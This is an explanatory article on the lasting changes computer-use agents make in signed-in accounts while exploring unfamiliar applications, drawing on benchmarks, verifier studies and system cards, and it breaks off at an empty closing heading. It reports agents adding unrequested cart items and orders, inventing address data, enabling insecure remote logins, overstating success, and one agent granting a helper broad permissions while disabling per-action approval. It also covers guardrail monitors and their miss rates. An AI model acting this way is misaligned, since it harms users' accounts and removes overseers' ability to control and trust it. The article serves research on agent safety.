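# What AI agents leave behind in real accounts when they explore unfamiliar applications

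## What does an agent leave behind when it explores a real account?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. A language model receives a picture of the screen and replies with an action, such as a click at a given point or a line of text to type. A program carries out the action and sends the model a new picture. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, lists 17 tools for this purpose, including ones for taking screenshots, clicking, scrolling and typing. The cycle repeats without input from the user until the model stops requesting actions or the program reaches its limit on rounds. The model can also request several actions together, so a multi-step operation can finish in a single round.

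A few of these tools, such as the one for screenshots, only read the screen and don't change anything in the application. But a left click can open a help page or start a subscription, depending on what is under the cursor. An agent can usually predict what a click will do in familiar software, but in unfamiliar software, clicking is often the quickest way to find out.

### Why agents try software out

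Agents often encounter unfamiliar software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *OSExpert* that developers train today's agents largely on human demonstrations from around 100 digital environments, and that the skills they learn transfer poorly to other interfaces. One remedy is to let the agent explore an application and save what it learns. Such a run is an exploratory session, whether or not the agent also has a task to finish. The idea is older than language-model agents, and *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) traces it to automatic testing of mobile apps. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical user interfaces (GUIs), describes a range of current versions, including a phone agent that explores only when it starts in a new environment with no prior knowledge of it.

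How much an exploratory session changes an account depends on how the agent explores. The explorer in *AUTO-Explorer* (2025) clicks a random button it has not clicked before, then compares the screen elements before and after the click to find new ones. This method of choosing buttons treats one marked "Start free trial" the same as one marked "Help".

Liu and colleagues use a more orderly search. Their system keeps a stack of places still to explore, each stored with the sequence of actions that leads there. To return to a place, it restarts the environment and replays the sequence. This works well in a test environment, where a restart clears away what the last attempt did, but an online shop offers no such restart. If the path to some screen runs through "Add address", every replay would presumably add another address. This is an inference from the algorithm, which Liu and colleagues ran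 in six test environments rather than in real shopping accounts.

Some agents are told to change things as they explore. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026), an agent did three exploratory tasks in each phone app. In the first, it looked over the layout and main controls. In the second, it found the settings, changed one "safe and reversible" option and checked that the new value showed on the screen. The task description doesn't include changing the option back. In the third, it created, updated and deleted an item, with a unique label in the item's name to distinguish it from existing data. A model then turned the recordings into a guide, which had to list the controls that can save, delete, send, purchase, publish or persist a setting.

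Agents did no better with the guides, completing 71.4% of benchmark tasks with them and 74.7% without, a gap about as large as the spread between runs. The agents worked only in emulators, software copies of a phone that researchers can reset. Lee and colleagues also dropped the Instagram and Walmart tasks from one benchmark because remote servers govern those apps and make tests unstable. In apps like these, an agent's changes would outlast the session.

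### Why a signed-in account keeps the changes

*TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktops for agents, uses the term "ambient authority" for the problem that an agent often inherits all the privileges of the user whose machine it controls. In the logged-in mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser, for example, the agent uses the user's credentials on every site where the user has signed in, so it can read and send email from that person's Gmail account, according to the security firm Zenity Labs. Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which OpenAI says the agent uses no existing cookies and enters none of the user's accounts without specific approval.

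Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. According to OpenAI's privacy guidance, sites use them to keep people signed in, remember settings or track usage. When an agent clicks inside a signed-in session, the request usually reaches the server with the user's cookie attached, and the server records the result under the user's account. Accounts are meant to keep such records between visits. *TClone* observes that existing desktops do not distinguish speculative actions, which an agent is only trying out, from committed ones. The same is true of ordinary web shops.

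Running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, protects the files on the user's own computer, but it has no effect on an address the agent has saved on a shop's server, which is outside the sandbox. Anthropic tells developers to use a sandbox, and also warns that logging in to applications raises the danger from prompt injection, meaning instructions that somebody has planted in a page for the agent to follow.

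### Residue and contamination

Persistent state is whatever survives closing the page, such as server records, settings, cookies and histories. Temporary state, such as scroll position or an open menu, disappears when the page closes or reloads. A state-changing action alters persistent state, whether or not the agent meant it to. Even opening a page can qualify, because many sites record the visit.

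*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, uses "persistent state" more broadly to include the agent's memories, permissions and list of open tasks. The narrower sense is more useful here, because an agent's notes about an account may not match the account itself.

Residue is any lasting change that an agent makes to an account, that the user did not ask for, and that remains after the session ends. An item that the agent creates and then permanently deletes is not residue, but a copy left in the trash folder is. Contamination is residue that changes what the user or a later agent sees, concludes or does. A forgotten draft is only residue if nobody opens it again, but it becomes contamination if a later agent mistakes it for the user's own unfinished letter.

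An invented example makes this easier to follow. A user has an account at an online shop and a webmail account to which the shop sends its messages. The user asks an agent to learn how both work, so that it can run errands there later. During the session the agent

- opens 25 product pages,
- puts 2 items in the cart,
- starts a 30-day trial of the shop's paid membership,
- turns off the notification that tells the user when an order has left the warehouse,
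- saves one draft email to the shop's customer service,
- creates one address record with a made-up street.

The agent then reports what it has learned, which is what the user wanted, and stops. The accounts now hold six changes that the user could in principle find and reverse one at a time, plus a record of 25 page views.

### The kinds of residue

The table shows where each kind of trace is normally found and what happens to it. The entries are inferred from how web applications are usually designed, not measured, and individual products differ.

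| Kind | Where it sits | What the user can see | Who else it can affect | What time does to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Mail or document server | An entry in the drafts folder | Nobody, unless others share the mailbox or someone sends it | Usually nothing |
| Created record | The application's database | An entry in an address book, calendar or similar list | People who share the list | Nothing, until somebody uses the record |
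| Switched setting | Account preferences on the server, sometimes only the device | A changed switch on a settings page | Colleagues, if the setting covers a shared workspace | The setting stays put while its consequences add up |
| Subscription or trial | The provider's billing system | An account page, often a confirmation email | Whoever pays the card bill | A trial can turn into a charge, then a recurring one |
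| Cart item | The shop's server, or a cookie for visitors without an account | The cart itself | Usually nobody | It may expire or end up in the next order |
| Viewing or search history | The site's own records | Sometimes a history page, often incomplete | People who share the account | It grows with every visit |

**Drafts** are usually the mildest kind, but the danger is that one gets sent. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of computer-use agents that go wrong without any malicious instruction, lists unintended messages among harmful behaviours inside applications. A sent draft has an external effect, meaning a consequence outside whatever system one might later try to restore. Ding and colleagues point out that such effects, including payments and messages, often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own what it has changed.

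**Created records** can contain nonsense. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users. They report that when the user had not supplied an address, agents could enter invalid data, such as the word "example". That entry is easy to spot, but the made-up street in the invented shop account could pass for a relative's address, and it would appear in the list of delivery addresses at every checkout. The unique labels that Lee and colleagues put on their test items would be a simple precaution here.

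**Switched settings** are harder to notice because most people rarely visit the page that shows them. To the user, a disabled notification looks the same as having nothing to report. The harm grows slightly with each order that ships without a message, even though the setting hasn't changed again since the agent switched it. Changes to more important settings can do more harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* also lists weakened security features and altered public-facing account settings among the changes that agents can make beyond what the user intended.

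**Subscriptions and trials** are time-sensitive. Many trials ask for card details at the start and become paid subscriptions unless somebody cancels in time; others lapse. If the membership in the example converts to a paid subscription, the agent's click costs nothing at first but leads to a charge after 30 days. By then, the user may not connect the charge to the agent's session. The confirmation email is the best chance of catching it, provided the user reads it and no later agent files it away first.

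**Cart items** have the clearest documented case. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether an agent has done its job. In one recorded run, the task was to compare shipping options and delivery times for a car part at Amazon and AutoZone. The agent put the part in the cart, which nobody had asked it to do. The scoring criteria, which the system writes from the task alone, did not cover this. Rosset and colleagues therefore added a separate pass over each run to look for unrequested cart items, enrolments in unrequested services and similar actions, which they call unsolicited side effects. A cart item does no harm before checkout, but one user in the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues collected said an agent had accidentally ordered two items without telling them.

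**Viewing and search histories** exist in more than one place, so checking only one can mislead the user. The software developer Simon Willison notes that pages the agent visits in Atlas's agent mode do not enter the browser's own history. The shop can still keep its own record of the 25 product pages. A user who checked the browser history would find none of them, while the shop could go on treating all 25 as signs of the user's own interests. Everyone who shares the account would then see the results.

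The evidence for this inventory is uneven. Zhang and colleagues come closest to real accounts, but they relied on what users chose to post or recalled in interviews, and they selected the posts because something had gone wrong. This evidence shows that such things happen, but not how often. Rosset and colleagues used benchmark runs, and Lee and colleagues used emulators. None of the three studies counted everything that an exploratory session left in one person's real account.

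### What does not count as residue

Changes that the user asked for are not residue, however long they last. The boundary is less clear when the user asks the agent to explore. A user who says "learn how this shop works" has asked for knowledge of the shop and has not agreed to everything the agent might do to get it. If the agent starts a trial membership that stays active after it finishes exploring, the membership is residue. It would be part of the task if the user had said "start the trial and tell me what it includes."

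Residue is also separate from failure. Rosset and colleagues score how well an agent carried out its steps separately from whether the user got the result. In one of their examples, an agent finds the right product, but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart. The task fails, the agent gets full marks for execution, and the cart is unchanged. An agent could also report both delivery times correctly and still leave the car part in the cart. Rosset and colleagues would almost always mark such a run as a failure, because a user who wanted one product would not forgive an unrequested warranty. That rule is sensible for grading agents, but when describing an account it is better to keep failure and residue separate, since a run that everybody counts as a success may still leave something to clean up.

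They also distinguish what an agent can control, such as choosing the wrong product, from what it cannot, such as an item being out of stock. Residue can be divided in a similar way. An agent can avoid clicking the trial button, but it can hardly look at 25 products on a site that logs page views without adding to the log.

Residue can be destructive even when nobody intends harm, unlike deliberate damage, which requires someone who wants it, such as an attacker who plants instructions in a web page. One person whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed described an agent that accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. If the recording had belonged to an online account, the residue would have been a missing file.

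How much of such an account can undo, version history or automatic rollback restore? And how do any remaining changes affect what the user and later agents see and do there?

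## Why does looking around an application change it?

In the invented shop account, the trial membership came from a button that was clearly labeled as a commitment. An agent that was only looking around could have made all the other changes. It may have typed into the contact form to see what customer service accepts, opened "Add address" to see which fields the shop asks for, and moved the notification switch to see whether more options appeared underneath. People explore new applications the same way. Whether such a step changes the account depends on how the developer built the control, which is often not visible on the screen.

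### Interfaces that save what a visitor only tries

The designs below are common ones. As in the table of residue, the descriptions are inferences from ordinary web practice.

On an older kind of web form, text stays in the browser until the user presses "Save" or "Send", and closing the page discards it. With **autosave**, a script in the page waits for a pause in typing, then sends the text to the server, which stores it as a draft. An agent that types "test" to check whether a field accepts letters then leaves a draft that remains after the session ends. Leaving the page may not prevent this, because some editors save again when they close.

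Listing harmless actions is hard because the same action can have different effects on different sites. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collected human risk ratings for actions on real websites, and its rating scheme's examples of safe actions include typing a review without submitting it. On a site that saves reviews as the visitor types, this leaves a draft.

**Records created on opening** don't require the agent to type anything. Some applications create a document as soon as somebody clicks "New", because the server needs an identifier for it before anyone can attach a file or share it. The user sees an empty page called "Untitled" and may take it for a blank form. If an agent clicks "New", reads the field names and goes back, the empty document stays in the list, and clicking "New" again adds another.

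Switches that apply at once are easy to confuse with switches that wait for a "Save" button. If there is a "Save" button, an agent can move a switch, read whatever text appears below it and leave without changing the account, but if there isn't one, moving the switch changes the account immediately. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a system that searches websites by trying actions and backing out of them, classes toggling a checkbox as safe, which is true only on pages that wait for "Save".

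Like the disabled notification, a setting changed this way can go unnoticed. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang of the Reddit study) examines the effects of actions in phone apps. In one of its workshops, a participant recalled accidentally changing the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She didn't notice immediately, and the small change had a lasting effect on her learning.

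**Pre-ticked boxes** change nothing in the account until the agent submits the form. But multi-page forms often don't show the next page until the current one is complete, so an agent has to submit pages one and two to see page three. If page one has a pre-ticked newsletter box, the agent signs the user up without touching the box, and a log of its clicks would show only "Continue".

When an agent opens a message, the application marks it as read and, in some products, notifies the sender with a **read receipt**. The agent or the user can mark the message as unread again, but the sender has already seen the receipt. Even without a receipt, the change matters because many people use unread marks to keep track of what they still have to answer.

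**Logged views** require the least action from the agent, as the 25 product pages showed. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues observe that almost every action on a digital device leaves data that could influence later interactions or recommendations, and that simply opening an app can do so. They excluded these passive effects from their study because such effects are subtle and hard to quantify. That was reasonable for a study of deliberate actions, but an exploring agent can hardly avoid leaving this kind of trace.

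### What the web's own rule says about reading and writing

HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to communicate, distinguishes requests that read from requests that may write. Each request names a method. Clicking a link traditionally sends a GET request, which fetches information, while submitting a form sends a POST request, which delivers information to the server (thoughtbot, *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*). The current standard for these methods is RFC 9110, dated June 2022 (IPFYI, *RFC 9110*).

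The HTTP standard calls a request method "safe" if it is essentially read-only. MDN's *HTTP request methods*, part of a widely used manual for web developers, lists GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as safe, and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE as unsafe. An agent that caused only GET requests would therefore seem to leave an account unchanged.

But the definition concerns what the browser requests, and the server may do more. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that a server can still log a safe request or keep statistics on it. When the agent opens 25 product pages in the shop, its browser requests 25 pages and no changes. The shop then adds 25 views to the user's history without breaking the standard. MDN also mentions that browsers rely on safe methods for pre-fetching, which means loading a page before anyone opens it. A shop could presumably record a view of a product that the agent never opened.

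HTTP doesn't force developers to follow the rule that GET requests should only retrieve data. A link can use GET to cancel a newsletter or delete an item, and the server will do it as soon as somebody opens the address. Such links break the standard, but an agent following links has no way to tell which ones they are.

The rule also errs in the other direction, because many sites use POST for plain searches. A draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, gives the example of a request for ten feed items that match a search word, sorted by date. The request is sent as a POST because the search terms are in its body. It changes nothing, but the draft points out that an outsider can't readily tell this without specific knowledge of the server. InfoQ (2026) names the query language GraphQL and the search engine Elasticsearch as two widely used systems that send complex reads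 this way. On a site built with either, a monitor that treated every POST as a change would raise an alarm whenever the agent searched.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) addresses this half of the problem by defining a method that carries its search terms in the body, as POST does, but declares the request safe. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 10008. InfoQ expects adoption to take years, so for now a POST remains ambiguous. QUERY does nothing about GET requests that log a view.

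The MDN table also lists whether each method is idempotent, meaning that sending a request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. This matters when an agent repeats a step. PUT and DELETE are idempotent, but POST is not. If the shop switches off notifications with a PUT that sets them to "off", they stay off however often the agent replays the step. If it saves addresses with a POST, each replay probably adds another address, which is the risk with Liu and colleagues' search. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues add the case of a toggle, which returns to its original state only after an even number of clicks.

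The request method is of limited use to an agent deciding whether to click, because the agent sees a button, and on many modern pages a script chooses the request only after the click. Dihan and colleagues use the method as evidence of a change after the action, which is too late to prevent it. To avoid changing data by accident, an agent has to predict from the screen whether a click will do so.

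### How well models predict what a click will do

Before trying to predict the effects of actions in phone apps, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues identified the kinds of effects an action can have. In four workshops, 12 experts from a large technology company revised a draft list. The final list has 10 general categories with 35 specific ones. The general categories cover the user's intent, the effects on the interface, on the user and on other people, whether the action can be reversed, what reversing it leaves behind, what repeating it does, whether it depends on outside conditions, whether anyone can verify that it worked, and how long its effects last.

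The entries on reversal are the most useful for an exploratory session. The experts started with three levels of reversibility but decided these were too simple. Some actions can be reversed only for a while, such as sending a message that can be retracted within two minutes. Others become harder to reverse as a process moves on. For example, a customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Some reversals also leave traces. An undone edit stays in a shared document's history, and cancelling an order can produce a confirmation email.

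To test models on these categories, 15 participants used test accounts on a remotely hosted phone to record actions that they would not want an AI agent to perform unsupervised. They used a list of 97 apps and made 250 recordings, of which 209 were complete enough to rate. Trained annotators judged 26.8% of these to have minimal impact, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant. Five models then rated the recordings on the same scale. The most accurate was a version of GPT-4 that could process the screenshots and reason step by step. It scored 58.37%, only about nine percentage points above the 49.3% it would have scored by answering "moderate" every time.

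Judging reversibility was hard for people too. The first two annotators agreed on it in only 55.5% of cases, although they agreed on the overall impact level in 95.0%. The models were also sometimes too cautious. GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as a significant action when the history was already empty.

These models date from 2024, and their scores are now out of date. *WebGuard* studied the same question on websites, at a larger scale. Its annotators explored each site for up to an hour, looking for actions that change something, and labelled 4,939 actions on 193 sites. "Safe" actions have trivial effects that the user can undo immediately. "Low" actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as putting an item in a cart or changing the language. "High" actions have effects that are significant, are irreversible or may reach other people, such as sending an email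 or deleting an account.

Zheng and colleagues report that even the frontier models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got fewer than 60% of the labels right. After they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the data, its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised rose from 20% to 76%.

That is a large gain, but an exploratory session has many clicks, and the errors accumulate. If a checker recognises a share *r* of high-risk actions and its misses are independent, its chance of catching all *n* such actions is *r* to the power *n*. With *r* at 0.76 and five high-risk actions, that is about 25%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that even 95% would be too low where money or legal commitments are involved.

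In one example, the trained model rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, presumably because the word suggests a purchase, but on that site the button didn't necessarily place an order. The model had judged the button by its label, when the risk depended on what the site did after the click.

A later test gave similar results with a newer model. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate whole computers, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a guardrail, which judges each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Claude caught 48% of the unsafe actions, and 77% of its warnings were correct. DeAction, a guardrail that other researchers designed for a different benchmark, caught 21%.

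### Simulating the consequences first

Because labels mislead, several groups now have a model predict what the application will look like after an action and judge that prediction. Researchers call the predicting model a world model. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes one common version, which generates the next screen as a picture or web page for the agent to read. The paper gives payments and account deletion as cases where such predictions should help. *SeerGuard* (2026) instead describes in words what the action would do, then labels the predicted result as safe or unsafe.

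A correct prediction can leave out what matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update. A world model correctly predicts that the update will install successfully, but doesn't mention that it comes from an unverified source. Human judges found 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models plausible. The models did much worse when they had to decide whether the agent should go ahead, ask the user or stop. One of them let through only 0.08% of the unsafe actions, but it did so by blocking nearly everything, and it never identified a case where the agent should ask. An agent that followed that model's decisions would leave very little behind in the shop, but would also learn very little about it.

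Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether predictions improve what agents do. The agents worked under three conditions: without predictions, with predictions they could consult but were free to ignore, and with predictions of harm that blocked an action until the agent revised it. The table shows the scores, out of 100, on digital workflows, which were benchmark tasks rather than sessions in anyone's own account.

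| Agent's model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Tasks: no prediction | Tasks: advice | Tasks: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Advice made two of the four agents slightly less safe. The veto made all four safer on these tasks, but three completed less of their work. Its results on simulated household tasks were mixed. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

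Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions and found that safety gains could persist. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the prediction is accurate. They also found that a model could have good overall accuracy and still miss many risks, because most actions are harmless and it scores well by predicting that they are. Risk predictions got worse the further ahead the model had to look, so it may be harder to foresee that a trial will become a charge after 30 days.

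*How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) warns that wrong predictions can mislead an agent that relies on them without other safeguards, and recommends that users confirm sensitive operations.

### Why a newcomer predicts worst

If an exploring agent already knew what "Smart sync" did in an unfamiliar program, it would have no reason to click on it. An agent that prefers buttons it hasn't tried, like the one in *AUTO-Explorer*, therefore tends to click the controls whose effects it can least predict. Average benchmark scores probably overstate how well such an agent predicts the effects of its clicks while exploring, because they include many familiar buttons. This is an inference, as none of these studies measured prediction during exploration separately.

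The people in these studies had the same difficulty. In pilot runs for *From Interaction to Impact*, participants often couldn't tell whether they could complete an action until they reached its last step. One who wanted to change a password had to search through several tabs for the right page. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues responded by adding an exploration phase before the recording. The *WebGuard* annotators, who had training and up to an hour per site, sometimes had to carry out an action to judge its risk. They were instructed to do this only when they couldn't judge the risk otherwise, and they could revise a label after seeing what the action did.

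The agent also can't see the part of the application where lasting changes happen. Dihan and colleagues describe web environments as partially observable, meaning the agent sees the current page but not what the server holds. The page may look the same whether or not the shop has saved a draft. Sometimes the result never appears on a screen. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues give the example of someone who turns off a garden watering system by phone and, if the command fails, may not find out until the water bill arrives.

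Familiarity with similar products helps, but only to a point. Zheng and colleagues tested their trained model on rarely visited websites, where it was 84.6% accurate, although that test had only 143 actions. Its lowest accuracy was 75.2%, on social and entertainment sites, two categories they had left out of its training entirely. An obscure shop may therefore be less of a problem than a type of application that was missing from the model's training.

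Greater caution doesn't fully solve the problem either. *SafePred* (2026), which uses a world model as a guardrail for computer-use agents, reports that open models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. An agent can also predict an action's effect correctly and still click the wrong button. The user reports collected by Zhang and colleagues include cases where agents failed to locate elements or keep up with a changing page.

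### Most steps still leave nothing behind

Many of the actions an agent takes while exploring do not damage the account. Scrolling, opening a menu or hovering over an icon normally changes only temporary state. Dihan and colleagues write that safe actions make up most of the exploratory steps in their system. However, they count following a link as safe, so the share of harmless steps would be smaller on a shopping site that logs page views.

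Zhang, Schoop and colleagues had annotators rate samples from two older collections of recorded phone tasks, AndroidControl and MoTIF. Only 7.80% of the AndroidControl tasks and 1.86% of the MoTIF tasks were rated as having at least moderate impact. At those rates, 100 tasks would include between two and eight that a user might want to confirm first. Most of the tasks were browsing and searching, and the ratings ignored passive effects, so an agent that tries every control on a settings page could well exceed these rates.

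Agents can often inspect a page without changing anything. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) warns that an agent with no sense of which actions can be undone treats "Confirm Delete" like "Next", and recommends low-effort survey actions, such as hovering and scrolling, before any consequential one. In the invented shop, these would have shown the agent the notification switch, its label and perhaps a line of explanation. If the page had no "Save" button, the agent could have guessed that the switch took effect immediately and left it alone.

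## How often do agents make changes nobody asked for?

None of the studies discussed here directly counted the unrequested changes an agent leaves in a person's account. Such a study would be simple to design. A researcher would record the account's contents before and after an agent explored it, then exclude the changes the person had asked for. The studies' evidence comes instead from benchmark runs, tests designed to mislead agents, and complaints from users when something went wrong. Any figure for an exploratory session in a real account is therefore an inference.

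The figures also vary widely. In ordinary web benchmarks, a checking program found about one unrequested side effect per 120 runs. In deliberately difficult office tests, one recent model went wrong nearly one time in five. Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted and how they chose the tasks.

### Side effects in ordinary web tasks

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, the system that detected the car part in the shopping cart. They define an unsolicited side effect as "any lasting modification, enrollment, or addition not requested". This is close to the definition of residue, but the verifier examines only the run and never checks the account afterwards.

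The verifier writes its checklist before it looks at the run. In early versions, a single request to the model produced both the checklist and the scores, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent could meet. Writing the checklist first solved that problem, but a checklist written in advance can't cover every way a task might go wrong, so the verifier needs a separate pass for side effects.

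The search for side effects comes after the scoring. It counts only actions with material consequences that the checklist has not already penalised, and it deducts points according to how serious they are. It takes only one of the about 65 model requests in a typical run with 47 screenshots.

Rosset and colleagues ran the verifier on two agents across three benchmarks. Fara-7B is a small model built for computer use, and GPT-5 is a much larger general model from OpenAI. The table gives the average number of errors per run. "Hallucinations" are claims or actions that the screenshots contradict or don't support. "Transaction errors" are cases where the agent crossed a boundary such as checkout without permission, or stopped there despite having permission.

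| Benchmark | Agent | Runs | Side effects | Transaction errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 594 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.821 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 593 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.424 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 298 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.905 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 276 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 599 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 1.078 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 597 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.495 |

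Multiplying each rate by the number of runs gives about 24 side effects in 2,957 runs. This is a small number, but there are several reasons to treat it as a minimum.

The verifier counts some unrequested changes as other kinds of error. If an agent makes up a user's details, the verifier counts that as a hallucination. If the agent silently swaps an unavailable product for a similar one, it counts as a selection error. The made-up address in the invented shop account would therefore probably not appear in the side-effects column, although it would stay in the address book.

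The verifier also relies on the agent's actions and the screenshots, so it can detect a cart icon changing from 0 to 1 but would usually miss an autosaved draft or a logged page view.

The tasks may also have limited the changes agents made. Rosset and colleagues list login walls without credentials among the obstacles agents met. An agent that isn't signed in can fill a visitor's cart, but it can't switch off a notification in someone's account. The tasks also had a definite goal, so the agents had less reason to try unfamiliar controls. Both differences suggest that exploration in a signed-in account would leave more changes behind, though we can't estimate how many more from these figures.

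Finally, the verifier's accuracy at finding side effects is uncertain. Rosset and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgements of whether the agent had worked well and whether the task had succeeded, but not with a human count of side effects. The human judgements were also imperfect. After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on task success, 31 of them from success to failure.

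GPT-5 had twice as many side effects per run as Fara-7B on WebTailBench, although it had fewer than half as many hallucinations. The difference in side effects is roughly 12 cases against 6, so it may be chance. Another plausible explanation is that a more capable agent gets further into a site and reaches more controls that change something. GPT-5 also completed more of these tasks, 39.9% against 23.2% by the verifier's count. If this explanation is right, more capable agents won't necessarily leave fewer unrequested changes in accounts.

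### Tests that try to make agents go wrong

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* describes a method for provoking rare mistakes so that researchers can study them without waiting for them to happen. It starts with tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A language model generates a description of a harm that could plausibly occur during a task, then rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely while keeping the request innocent and realistic. An agent carries out the reworded task. If nothing goes wrong, the system uses what happened to revise the wording and tries again.

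With Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent, this search produced harm from up to 72.5% of the starting variants for operating-system tasks and 60.8% for tasks involving several applications. These figures measure how often a persistent search succeeded, not how often a normal request ends badly. The paper describes the behaviour as hard to capture from naturally occurring requests.

The harms the paper counts are also more serious than most residue. It counts only unsafe actions that the agent worked towards deliberately, as far as its written reasoning shows. It excludes actions that are merely irrelevant and slips such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save". An unwanted cart item would count as a side effect for Rosset and colleagues but probably not in this paper.

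The paper's main example is still useful because it involves a changed setting. A user wanted an account with limited rights on a computer that people log in to remotely. The agent set this up by turning on password logins for the whole machine, which made it easier to attack. It had misread a loosely worded request and treated the wider change as part of the job, rather than clicking the wrong thing. "Learn how this shop works" is an even looser request, since it doesn't specify which settings the agent may change.

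OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes tests in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The testers deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, items that looked alike and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

The testers ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

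| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Private data sent out | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

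Some rows are higher than the overall figure, presumably because each covers only the tests in which that outcome could occur. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so the choice of model made a larger difference than the added instructions. These results are encouraging, but they apply only to the outcomes in the table. None of OpenAI's categories covers a stray draft, an extra record, a change to an ordinary preference or a page view. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the same launch, lists unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvented controls as examples. An agent could score perfectly on all of these and still make most of the changes in the invented shop account.

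### Small changes add up over a long session

OpenAI comes closer to measuring small changes in a later appendix to the Astra card. The appendix covers "dots", agents that run on Astra, stay on permanently and handle one job after another. In one test, a dot received an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer this from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

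The testers saw no severe breaches, but they saw moderate ones in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in the middle and 19.7% of samples with ten. OpenAI defines moderate breaches as actions that go beyond the task but have limited consequences, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document.

The rate should rise somewhat in a longer session because the agent has more opportunities for error. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from 7 tasks to 12 would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The observed rate was higher, which could be chance or could mean that agents have more trouble keeping track of their permissions as tasks accumulate. An exploratory session resembles the longer test in that the agent takes many loosely connected steps without new instructions in between.

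OpenAI says that a reasonable user may not strongly object to a moderate violation. That seems fair for a single edit, but the user might strongly object after finding a dozen such edits, or after a colleague had relied on one.

Another result in the card suggests that minor problems are far more common than serious ones. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to agents and had Astra continue each from a point in the middle, while a language model simulated the computer's responses. An automatic monitor flagged 0.063% of the tasks at one of its two highest severity levels and 13.62% at a lower one. This ratio of about 200 to 1 isn't a ratio of small changes to large ones, because many of the minor flags were for overstated success rather than anything the agent had changed. Still, reporting only the serious flags would leave out nearly everything the monitor found.

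One of the serious flags did involve settings. A user had asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks and merge the fixes when they met certain conditions. Astra set it up, but also gave it permission to do everything the connected chat, source-code and task systems allowed, and turned off the requirement to approve individual actions. The helper would have worked, and the user might not have discovered the extra permissions until it used them.

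### What users notice and report

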